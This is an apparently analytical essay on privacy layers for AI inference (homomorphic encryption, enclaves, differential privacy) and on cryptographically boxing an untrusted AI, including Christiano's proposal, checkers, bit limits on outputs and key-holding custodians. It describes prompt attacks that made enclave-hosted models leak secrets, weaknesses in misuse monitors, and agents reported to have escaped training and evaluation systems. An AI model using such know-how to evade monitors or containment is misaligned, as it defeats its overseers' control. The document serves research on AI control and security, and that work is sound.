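If all five premises hold, the cloud operator learns a negligible amount about today's note, and the clerk learns at most what ε allows about a neighbour. A future attack on lattices would remove the first guarantee. The second would survive if the noise came from true randomness, but software normally stretches a short random seed into a long stream of numbers, which requires its own cryptographic assumption.

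### Which layers can replace each other

Homomorphic encryption and private training prevent different leaks, so the system needs both. Removing either one completely exposes a secret, however strong the other is. If a system depends on three such layers and each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 3%.

Two layers on the same route can protect data even if one fails. The hospital could send a homomorphically encrypted note to an enclave and keep the key. An operator who broke into the enclave would then find only ciphertext. The enclave would also attest that the server ran the right program, which homomorphic encryption doesn't check. But the layers provide this backup only if a single failure can't defeat both. If the hospital gave the enclave the decryption key, an operator who broke into the enclave could read the note.

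The table includes a relay, which hides who sent a request.

| Layer | What it hides | From whom | Assumption | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered encryption | Stored and travelling data | Thieves and eavesdroppers | Separate parties hold the keys | Almost no delay | One party gets all the keys, or reads the data during computation |
| Relay | The sender's address | The server | Relay and server don't collude | Some delay | A login or the text identifies the sender |
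| Homomorphic encryption | Prompt, activations and answer | Cloud operator and provider | Lattice problems stay hard | Thousands of times slower | Shared results expose the key, or the server alters the computation |
| Hardware enclave | Prompt, answer and weights | Cloud operator | The chip and its signing keys are sound | 1 to 8% slower when well configured | Physical attacks, side channels or a flaw in the approved program |
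| Differential privacy | One record's effect on the model | Anyone who sees the answers or weights | The noise is correct and secret | Less accurate answers | Repeated facts, a large ε or uncounted releases |

Trieu and colleagues compared response times in one simulation, based on timings from real hardware, in which 70 users shared a small system that classified heartbeats. The average response took 0.185 seconds with a privately trained model, 76.8 seconds with secure multi-party computation among three machines, and 3,102 seconds with homomorphic encryption. Requests under homomorphic encryption spent about 2,430 of those seconds waiting in the queue, so slow encryption delays responses from a busy service by more than the time needed to process a single request.

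### Apple's photo search

Apple combined three of these layers in Enhanced Visual Search, a feature from 2024 that recognises landmarks in users' photos. It works roughly as follows:

1. The phone finds a part of a photo that may show a landmark and turns it into a list of numbers.
2. It encrypts the list with BFV, an exact homomorphic scheme, and names the section of Apple's database to search.
3. A relay run by another company forwards the request without the phone's address.
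4. The server compares the encrypted list with every entry in that section and returns encrypted scores, which the phone decrypts.

Searching the whole database for every photo would take too much computation, so the phone reveals which section to search. But each section contains similar-looking places, so its label reveals something about the photo. To hide this, phones also send fake requests. Apple's *Scalable Private Search with Wally* (2024) describes this approach. The server sees only how many requests each section receives, and the fakes make that total differentially private. Each phone has to send fewer fakes as more phones take part, because they all contribute to the same noise.

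In this system, each layer depends on the others. Without the encryption, the server could read the lists and discard the fakes. Without the relay, the server could count each phone's requests separately, so other phones' fakes would no longer help hide that phone's real requests. Without the fakes, a single request to a rarely used section would reveal that somebody had photographed one of a few places.

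Apple gave the parameters as ε = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶. At that ε, an observer who thought it 50% likely that a user had searched a certain section could become at most about 69% sure. If this figure covers one round of requests, 30 rounds could reach ε = 24 by simple addition, so the protection over several years depends on how Apple counts the rounds.

Most of the public criticism in late 2024 was about consent. Apple had turned the feature on by default, so phones could send encrypted data about photos before their owners had heard of the feature. A user who doesn't want any data to leave the phone has a reasonable objection even if the bound is correct.

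Users also have to trust that the software applies the settings Apple describes. Ge and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of Apple's differential privacy framework, which found that one component uploaded data with differential privacy switched off. They don't connect this finding to photo search.

### Sphinx

An earlier combination, *Sphinx* (Tian, Zeng and colleagues, 2022), used differential privacy to avoid some of the encryption. It was designed for a client that wants a cloud server to train a model on the client's data and then run it. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by weights and adds numbers called biases. Sphinx encrypts the biases with CKKS but leaves the weights readable, protected only by noise.

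In each training step, the client encrypts a batch of examples and the server computes encrypted gradients. The server updates the biases itself and returns the gradients for the weights. The client decrypts, clips and averages these gradients, adds Gaussian noise, and sends the result back. The server never sees an exact gradient, and the client doesn't have to trust the server to add the noise.

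Readable weights save time because CKKS multiplies a ciphertext by a known number much faster than by another ciphertext. With one set of parameters, Tian and colleagues measured 78 microseconds for the first operation and 228 for the second, which also normally needs a clean-up step that took another 1,257 microseconds. Sphinx trained 35 times as fast as a fully encrypted system. It reached 96% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, similar to ordinary private training.

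To classify a new image, the client masks it with random numbers, much as in Slalom, and the server multiplies the masked data by the weights. Classifying a digit this way took 0.05 seconds, about 10,000 times faster than under full encryption. But the client computes all the nonlinear functions itself, so it has to stay online and sees every intermediate result. That works when the client owns the model, but in the hospital's case those results would help a customer copy the provider's weights.

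The guarantee also depends on the biases staying encrypted. Sphinx adds noise only to the weights' gradients, so if the client later published the whole model, the ε from training would not cover the biases.

### Certifying that the noise was added

A hospital can't tell from a model's answers whether the provider really trained it privately. A zero-knowledge proof could settle this, but Ge and colleagues report that existing proofs can slow training more than a thousandfold even for models with 10 million weights. Their own system, published in September 2026, has a CPU enclave supervise an ordinary GPU:

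1. The GPU computes and clips the gradients, then commits to their average.
2. The enclave secretly decides, with a probability of 10%, whether to recompute that step and compare the results.
3. The enclave generates the noise, updates the model and gives the GPU the random seed for the noise, so that both have the same weights.
4. If every check succeeds, the enclave signs a certificate for the finished model.

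The GPU gets the seed only after it has committed to its result, so it can't return a gradient that cancels the noise. The provider learns the noise, but it gains little from this because it already has the records. It must not publish the seeds, because anyone with the seeds and the model at successive steps could subtract the noise.

On language tasks, the system took 4.4 to 14.9% longer than private training without checks. Running everything in the CPU enclave would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long. The tests used versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which are much smaller than the hospital's model would be.

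The two processors round numbers differently, so an honest GPU's results never exactly match the enclave's. The enclave has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest GPU could hide small changes among them. Ge and colleagues therefore keep a running total of the differences found in checked steps and stop the training if the total grows too large.

A provider that cheats in 50 steps has a 99.5% chance of being caught, because the chance of escaping every check is 0.9⁵⁰. A provider that cheats once escapes 90% of the time, and that one step can greatly weaken the privacy guarantee. In an honest step, one record has only a small effect on the batch's average gradient, but a cheating provider could submit a gradient that points one way if a chosen patient is in the data and the opposite way if not. With 10,000 records and 10,000 steps, one such step multiplies ε by about 200 under their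 approximate formula, so a certified ε of 2 could actually be about 400.

Ge and colleagues reply that a provider would cheat to get a better model, and exposing one patient doesn't improve the model. When they simulated 50 cheating steps aimed at accuracy, most models improved by less than a percentage point, and membership attacks worked no better than on honestly trained models. This is a reasonable argument about commercial incentives, but it doesn't cover an employee who wants one patient's record. The certificate therefore gives strong evidence against widespread cheating but no worst-case bound for each patient.

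The certificate also depends on the enclave. The experiments used AMD's SEV-SNP, which the Mior attack broke in 2026. An operator who could change the enclave's memory could presumably forge the result.

### Leaks from a sealed model

Duddu and He measured what happens when a model runs in an enclave but nothing limits its answers. They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, an Intel CPU enclave and an H100 in protected mode. In the first task, the model held a private document and other people asked questions about it. In the second, it found what several private collections had in common, and in the third, it used a database to answer questions.

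The attackers only sent questions. Some wrote prompts filled with examples of a model revealing secrets, while others asked for a debugging mode or had the model play a role. Without defences, the answers revealed sensitive details in 49 to 100% of these attempts, even though the enclave worked correctly throughout.

Duddu and He then added two defences. They trained the models to withhold the sensitive details even when an adversary altered their internal activations, and they ran a second language model in the enclave to check each answer and rewrite it if it found a leak. With both defences, at most 4% of these attacks succeeded. Training alone was less reliable, especially in a separate test where attackers asked the model to describe or spell out a secret. For one model answering from the database, training raised the share of answers that repeated the secret from 61% to 89%. Adding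 the checking model cut that to 5%, the highest rate in any test with both defences.

A model took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a question about a document. Checking the answer took another 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it took 29.4 more. Accuracy on general knowledge and common-sense questions fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

The remaining 4% could matter a great deal to a patient. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 20 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The measured rates are also a lower bound, as Duddu and He acknowledge, because the count included only details that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive. The tool looked for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, so revealing a diagnosis would not have counted as a leak.

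These defences have no ε. Suppose a filter lets a patient's name through in 1% of answers when the patient's file is present, and the name never appears otherwise. No finite ε covers an output that is possible in one case and impossible in the other, so differential privacy would hold only with a δ of at least 0.01, which is far too large. A proof would also have to cover every possible question, but the experiments cover only the attacks the researchers tried. Duddu and He call their guarantees empirical and note that methods for proving such bounds do not yet scale to large models.

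### RobPI: noise against a dishonest customer

Encrypted inference can also help a customer manipulate the model. Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *RobPI*, consider a face-recognition system that runs under homomorphic encryption. The customer encrypts an image, the server processes it, and the customer decrypts a score for each possible identity. A dishonest customer changes the image slightly, keeps the change if the scores move in the right direction, and repeats this until the system mistakes the customer for an administrator. Because the images are encrypted, the server can't see that they are nearly identical.

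On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this attack made the model choose a particular wrong answer 94.2% of the time, with about 200 queries on average. RobPI has the server add Gaussian noise to the encrypted scores, so the customer often can't tell whether a change to the image helped. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a model trained to handle noise, 91.9% of such attacks failed. When the attacker would accept any wrong answer, only 63.4% failed. The model classified 74.6% of unaltered images correctly.

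An attacker can also send each image several times and average the scores. With three copies, the share of failed attacks fell from 91.9% to 83.5%. More copies helped the attacker less, because the researchers limited the total to about 300 queries. They report that noise with an average of 3 instead of 0 restored most of the protection. It's unclear why, since a constant added to every score cancels out when the attacker compares two answers.

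RobPI measures how often a customer can manipulate a result, not what the scores reveal about a training record. Xue and colleagues give no ε, and their noise alone doesn't imply a useful one because nothing limits how far one record can move the scores. If the scores were probabilities and one record could shift all the probability from one identity to another, noise of 0.1 would allow an average privacy loss of 100 for a single answer. Private training avoids this problem by clipping each record's gradient.

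### Who adds the noise, and where

Someone other than the observer must add the noise. If the hospital holds the key and the clerk is the suspect, the provider must add noise before the hospital decrypts the answer, or use a model trained with differential privacy. If the server is the suspect, the client can add the noise, as in Sphinx. When several hospitals share a key, each can add part of the noise, but those that collude can subtract their own parts, so the noise from the others must be large enough on its own.

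Encryption can also weaken noise that the server adds to the input. Networks designed for homomorphic encryption often use simple polynomials such as squares, and Xue and colleagues found that these shrink this noise. An earlier defence that added noise to the input stopped 39.2% of the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, while adding noise to the output stopped 88%, even without the extra training.

Clipping is awkward under encryption because the server has to compare a gradient's length with a limit and can't read either the length or the result. Sphinx avoids this by returning the gradients to the client. A server that approximated the comparison with a polynomial instead would clip inexactly. If some gradients ended up 5% longer than the limit, the noise would have to be 5% larger to give the same ε.

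Each layer also reduces precision, although the same noise may protect both the patients and the key. The earlier example of a count with ε = 1 used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 4.9. Flooding a CKKS result for 1,024 releases, at 64 bits of statistical security, requires noise about 120 trillion times as large as the scheme's worst-case error. If that error is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, the noise already added to the count should be enough for both.

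### Monitoring for misuse

Providers read requests for legitimate reasons, such as finding customers who are building weapons or copying the model, and homomorphic encryption prevents this. The server could run a misuse classifier on the encrypted prompt, but the result would be encrypted under the customer's key, and a dishonest customer would be unlikely to report it. The provider would still see how many requests each account sent and when, unless a relay hid that too. Those request patterns might reveal large-scale distillation but not a single dangerous question.

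An enclave leaves more options because a monitor can run inside it and read the request. Duddu and He's second model shows that such a monitor is feasible, although theirs looks for leaks of private data, not misuse. A misuse monitor could refuse a dangerous request without telling anyone outside. But if the provider wants to investigate or close the account, the enclave has to send an alert, which is another release of information about the prompt.

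An alert system that flags one request in a thousand leaks only about 0.01 bits per request on average, but it reveals much more about a hospital whose note on a poisoning sets off an alert. Differential privacy can't fix this, because an alert is useful only if it depends strongly on the prompt. At ε = 1 for the prompt, a monitor that flagged 0.1% of harmless requests could flag at most about 0.27% of dangerous ones.

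The hospital would also want to know what the monitor looks for, since a provider could use the same alert to find every note that mentions HIV. Attestation can show that an approved monitor is running, but someone still has to inspect its rules. Publishing the rules would help attackers avoid detection, so the provider would probably prefer a confidential audit, which would require the hospital to trust the auditor.

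## Running an untrusted AI inside encryption

Homomorphic encryption keeps a hospital's note secret from the computer that processes it. It could also protect people from a dangerous program, because a computer that can't decrypt the program it is running can't behave differently depending on what the program does. Some researchers have therefore proposed running an untrusted AI under encryption. The operators would own both the computer and the key, and the adversary would be the program.

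### Christiano's cryptographic box

The best-known proposal comes from Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. Suppose researchers have a very capable AI that might do great harm if they simply ran it. They want it to design a second AI that is safe. Christiano assumed, optimistically, that a program could check automatically whether a design was safe. The procedure is then:

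1. The operators encrypt the AI's code, along with any data it needs, and keep the secret key away from the computer.
2. The computer runs the encrypted AI for a limited time, which produces an encrypted output.
3. The operators delete the AI and run the checking program on its output, still under encryption. The result is a single encrypted bit.
4. They decrypt only that bit. If it says "fail", they decrypt nothing else.
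5. If it says "pass", they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only what it produces.

Homomorphic encryption normally applies a known function to hidden data, but here the program has to be hidden too. Christiano's solution is to treat the AI's code as data, encrypting it and giving it as input to a known function, an interpreter that reads code and runs it. For a neural network, the architecture could be public and the weights encrypted.

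Current systems don't encrypt the model's weights. Fan and colleagues encrypt the prompt but leave Llama's weights readable, so the computer's behaviour could still depend on them. Encrypting the weights too would mean multiplying ciphertexts by each other throughout. Tian and colleagues' timings for Sphinx show that multiplying two ciphertexts takes up to 19 times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by a known number.

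### The argument by reduction

Suppose an observer watches the computer while it runs the encrypted AI. The observer can measure the computer's heat and radio emissions, or wait to see whether anything unusual happens in the world. The observer then reports whether there was an effect. Let p be the probability that the observer reports an effect, and let p′ be the same probability when the computer runs an encrypted harmless program of the same length.

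1. Suppose p and p′ differed noticeably.
2. An attacker in the indistinguishability game could then submit the AI and the harmless program as the two messages, and receive an encryption of one of them.
3. The attacker could run it, ask the observer, and guess which program it was more often than chance allows.
4. This would break the encryption. If the encryption is secure, p and p′ must therefore be almost equal.

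Cryptographers call this kind of argument a reduction. It applies to any effect that an observer with limited computing power could detect, including a catastrophe. If running the harmless program has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a fire in the data centre, running the AI has practically the same chance.

The argument doesn't depend on how intelligent the AI is, and no one has to list the ways it might send a signal, as Lampson tried to do for ordinary programs. For example, the AI can't signal through timing, because an encrypted program runs every branch and loop in full, according to Kun's *fhe overview* (2024).

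Some weaknesses that worried the hospital matter less here. A dishonest server could alter the hospital's answer, but here the operators run the server themselves, and the AI cannot make it depart from the procedure.

### Keeping the key apart

The reduction covers only a computer that doesn't have the secret key. Whoever decrypts the result needs the key, and a computer that holds the key could read everything the AI wrote. Christiano noted that calculations with the key can also physically leak information about it.

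An operator who sees "fail" might also decrypt the rejected output out of curiosity. Christiano agreed that this was a problem and suggested destroying the original key, leaving only a restricted one that works on approved outputs. A functional encryption key could in principle do this by returning the output if it passes the check and only the word "fail" otherwise. Christiano thought experts could work out such a key but didn't give a construction.

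In a later comment, he wrote that indistinguishability obfuscation would be a more natural tool. It hides how a program works while letting anyone run it, so the operators could run a program containing the key without being able to extract the key. He expected obfuscation to be even slower than homomorphic encryption.

The scheme also has to meet the stronger security definition, IND-CPAᴰ, if anyone who sees the ciphertexts learns the decrypted result, even if that result is only one bit.

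### Could the AI break the encryption?

*Governable AI* (2025) argues that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. The paper calculates that this would take about 10⁴⁷ years for a 256-bit key, even if eight billion people each contributed a 128-core processor.

This overstates what cryptographers have proved. Trying every key is the slowest attack, and for most systems nobody has ruled out a faster one. Two of the hard problems that *Governable AI* cites, factoring and discrete logarithms, would be easy for a large quantum computer.

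Christiano claimed only that the AI can't outwit the proof if the assumptions are true. He acknowledged that the proof might contain a mistake, physics might differ from what physicists expect, or the underlying problem might be easier than he thought. AI systems have already begun to test such assumptions. An Anthropic model produced an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, which Green (2026) discusses in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, and Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices followed in November. If the lattice assumption were false, the operators would no longer have a proof, but that wouldn't mean any particular AI could affect the outside.

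### Can anyone check the output?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that safe AI is very hard to build, raised a different objection in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that the scheme is useful only if people can build a hostile superintelligence, can't build a safe AI directly, and can prove that an AI is safe even though a hostile superintelligence designed it. He thought this combination was very unlikely.

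His reason was that the proofs he had in mind would start from a fairly simple AI built by people with good intentions, and show that it kept those intentions as it rewrote itself. Proving that a finished mind from a hostile designer was safe would require considerably stronger methods, and he expected that anyone who had them could build a safe AI without help.

Christiano replied that the AI would supply the proof, and that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. People would only need a formal language for stating what "safe" means, though he granted that this might be as hard as the original problem. Elsewhere in the discussion, he wrote that the weak point was "the friendliness test, not the quarantine".

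The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Christiano defends the box and Yudkowsky's objection would apply even if the box were perfect. Yudkowsky probably has the better argument about designing a safe AI, since there is still no accepted formal definition of what a checker should look for.

The checker must also never approve a dangerous design, though it can reject many safe ones without causing harm. Christiano pointed out that any wrong approvals matter, because a superhuman AI would be searching for them. A checker that wrongly approved one design in a billion would be excellent in ordinary testing but could still be unsafe here. One commenter suggested combining several checkers that work in different ways. If two checkers each had a 50% chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that both did would be only 25%, provided the flaws were independent. Another commenter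 replied that nobody could be confident that they were.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people. For any program T, one can build a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if T finishes, so a perfect harm checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

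But Christiano's checker can reject any program without a valid proof of safety, including many harmless ones. It doesn't have to determine whether every program is safe, so the result by Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't rule this out.

Checking is much more practical for narrow conditions. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an AI agent attach to each action a short cryptographic proof that the action satisfies a written policy. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its computation. A policy might, for example, limit payments to less than $1,000. The proof would show only that the action met the stated condition, so somebody still has to choose the right condition.

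### Counting what the AI can say

When the checker can't guarantee that an output is safe, the operators can still limit how many different outputs the AI can send. Suppose they ask for two whole numbers greater than 1, smaller first, whose product is 8,633. Only 89 and 97 pass the check. The AI can either give this answer or fail, so it controls one bit, however capable it is. If 1,023 different answers would pass, the AI can choose among 1,024 outcomes, including failure, so it controls 10 bits.

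Differential privacy doesn't provide a limit of this kind. It restricts only how much an output depends on one person's record. A program that prints the same harmful instructions for every dataset satisfies the definition with ε = 0, because its output doesn't depend on any record. The definition could be applied with the AI's chosen message as the record, but the noise needed for a low ε would make correct answers as hard to recognise as harmful ones.

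The number of possible outputs does bound the probability of harm, by an argument similar to the one behind the 2ⁿ bound on leakage. Let q be the probability of harm if the operators received a uniformly random n-bit message. Since q is the average over all 2ⁿ messages, the probability of harm from the worst message is at most 2ⁿ × q. With a one-bit output, the AI can at most double the risk of choosing the bit by coin toss. For long answers, this bound is as useless as the one on leakage.

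Even a one-bit output could kill a patient if a hospital let an untrusted AI decide whether to operate. The AI's operators have to consider in advance how they would respond to each possible output, which they can do for two outputs but not for a million. Repeated use makes this harder, since an AI that picks one of 100 diagnoses controls 6.6 bits per note, or about 6,600 bits over a thousand notes.

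*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a looser form of the box, in which a person with the key can decrypt the AI's predictions and actions at any time. The encryption protects the computation just as well, but the person reads text that the AI composed without restriction.

*On Controllability of AI* quotes Chalmers as saying that a truly leakproof box is "impossible, or at least pointless". If its assumptions hold, the reduction rebuts the claim that such a box is impossible. The claim that it is pointless is harder to rebut, because the AI is useful only if some output leaves the box, and the most useful outputs are often long and hard to check.

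### Terrisse's alternative: three computers that share the work

Homomorphic encryption depends on an assumption that some problem is hard to solve. In *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023), Terrisse planned to avoid such an assumption by using a quantum encryption scheme that seemed to hide a program even from an observer with unlimited computing power. The follow-up, *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy*, reported a flaw in the scheme and a repair that covered only some quantum operations.

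In July 2026, Terrisse proposed secure multi-party computation instead, using methods from the 1980s. Shamir's secret sharing, the method for splitting a key among trustees, can also split the AI's code and data among three computers, which then run the program on their shares.

The earlier example split the number 4 into shares of 9, 3 and 8, modulo 11. Splitting the number 2 in the same way, with 1 as the random number, gives shares of 3, 4 and 5. Each computer then adds or multiplies its own two shares.

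| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 9 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Second secret | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Product | 5 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Any two computers could recover the sum from their shares, as in the earlier example.

The product takes more work. The shares of a secret lie on a straight line when plotted against the computers' numbers, but multiplying two lines gives a curve, and finding a curve takes three points. Here the hidden number is 3 × 5 − 3 × 1 + 7 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11. After another multiplication, three shares would no longer be enough. The computers therefore have to turn the curve back into a line:

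1. They jointly create a random number that none of them knows, say 5, with shares of 7, 9 and 0.
2. They combine their shares to reveal the product plus this number, which is 13, or 2 modulo 11. This tells them nothing about the product, because every possible product fits exactly one random number.
3. Each computer subtracts its share of the random number from 2, which gives 6, 4 and 2. These lie on a line that hides 8.

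Addition and multiplication are enough to build any computation, so the computers can run a whole program this way. A single computer receives only random-looking numbers, whatever the program is, so its behaviour can't depend on the program, even if the lattice problem turns out to be easy.

The guarantee also requires that at most one computer leaks, because two that pooled their shares could reconstruct everything. The connections between the computers must stay private, the random numbers must be truly random, and all three computers must follow the protocol, although more complicated versions tolerate some cheating. The proof covers each computer separately but not the combined physical effects of two, so Terrisse recommends placing them at least a kilometre apart in shielded, well-guarded buildings.

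Physically isolating the AI instead of encrypting its computation means relying on buildings, cables and staff rather than on the difficulty of a lattice problem. This may be worthwhile for operators who can inspect their own sites, since nobody can inspect a lattice problem for undiscovered shortcuts. The AI's output still has to pass the same check.

### What a threefold slowdown shows

Terrisse tested the method on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours. Each step took about a second, three times as long as it took without protection. In a comment on Christiano's post, Terrisse described the method as orders of magnitude faster than homomorphic encryption.

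The test provides little evidence about how a large language model would perform. All three parties ran on one machine, so no messages had to travel. Separate computers must exchange messages for every multiplication. Multiplications that don't depend on each other can share a message, but a deep computation, in which many multiplications depend on earlier ones, needs many rounds. Terrisse puts the delay between opposite sides of the Earth at about 0.05 seconds. If one token took 1,290 rounds, which is the combined depth of the polynomials in Themis, the delay alone would be about 65 seconds. At a distance of one kilometre, it would be about 4 milliseconds.

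The amount of data the computers must exchange is a bigger obstacle. The Game of Life works on single bits, but multiplying two 16-bit numbers bit by bit takes at least 256 one-bit multiplications by the schoolbook method. A model with 8 billion weights would therefore need about 2 trillion of them per token. If each computer sent 2 bits to each of the others for each one, it would send about a terabyte per token, which takes 14 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Sharing whole numbers instead of bits would reduce this greatly, because the computers could add up many products before each exchange.

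Better tests of language models exist, though they make different assumptions. *FuseFSS* (2026) ran BERT-large, which has about 340 million weights, on 128 tokens using two servers with one workstation GPU each. It cut the response time of the best earlier system of its type by 25.7%, but it relies on a computational assumption, and the servers need new key material for every run. In the simulation by Trieu and colleagues, three-party computation increased the average response time, including time in a queue, about 400-fold. The slowdown for a large model is therefore probably well above threefold, though it may be far below that of homomorphic encryption.

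### Would anyone pay for it?

*The Pragmatic Side of Cryptographically Boxing AI* (2024), an essay since revised, argues that the slowdown makes running an AI inside encryption impractical. Measured running times of encrypted models show that its formula for how the slowdown grows with depth is wrong, but slowdowns in the thousands do occur. The essay adds that companies develop AI in order to deploy it, so they have little reason to confine it. Even if the slowdown fell to ten times, a company would have to spend ten times its normal computing budget to run its AI this way. The original version put the possible slowdown with special hardware at one to ten times, while the revision puts the best case at 10 to 100 times.

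The essay's proposal covers the whole development process, including training. Encrypting only the finished model would take far less computation. A 300-token answer would cost about $300, based on the earlier estimate of $16 and a factor of 19 for encrypted weights. A laboratory might pay that for a rare question whose answer it could check. But encrypting only the finished model would leave the AI outside the encryption during training. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, discusses agents that got out of AI companies' training and evaluation systems that year.

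Green mainly argues that agents need access to information to be useful. A sealed AI can't search the web or use tools, because each request would be another output. If the operators monitor the requests instead of blocking them, there are too many for people to read, so another AI has to read them, and the operators must be able to trust that AI. Christiano's checker avoids this problem only when it is simple enough for people to verify.

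Christiano still considers the cryptography sound but no longer endorses the proposal. In a comment on *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption*, he called even a tenfold slowdown hard to accept. He expected widely deployed AI systems to cause serious trouble well before an AI used in such a limited way could transform the world. He also thought less demanding protections against side channels would be enough. Another commenter favoured the idea for political reasons, arguing that policymakers understand containment and can prepare for it years ahead.

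The argument from incentives is strong for commercial products. It is weaker for a single experiment that a laboratory or government would otherwise consider too dangerous to run, because the alternative is getting no answer.

### Who would hold the keys?

The 2024 essay also warns that a successful box would concentrate power, which could be as dangerous as an AI with bad goals. Whoever controlled the keys and the checker would decide whether anyone could use a superintelligent AI.

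A company that keeps an unencrypted AI on its own servers already decides who may use it, so encryption doesn't create all of this power. But it does make it harder for outsiders, and even for the operators, to see what the AI is doing.

One remedy is threshold decryption, which requires several key holders to cooperate. The essay suggests also dividing the computation among them, and estimates that this would slow it by at least another factor of 100. But the holders can share control of the key without dividing the computation, which adds work only when they decrypt something. Terrisse's method divides the computation without using homomorphic encryption, so the slowdowns from division and encryption don't multiply.

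*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes giving shares of the key to a diverse group of custodians, who would watch what goes into and comes out of the AI. If it behaved badly, they would destroy enough shares to make the key unusable. With a 3-of-5 split, any three custodians could either shut the AI off permanently or release it. Requiring all five would let each custodian block a release, but would make it easier to lose the key by accident. The custodians would also have to read the AI's outputs to judge its behaviour, so the AI would have far more than one bit to influence them with.
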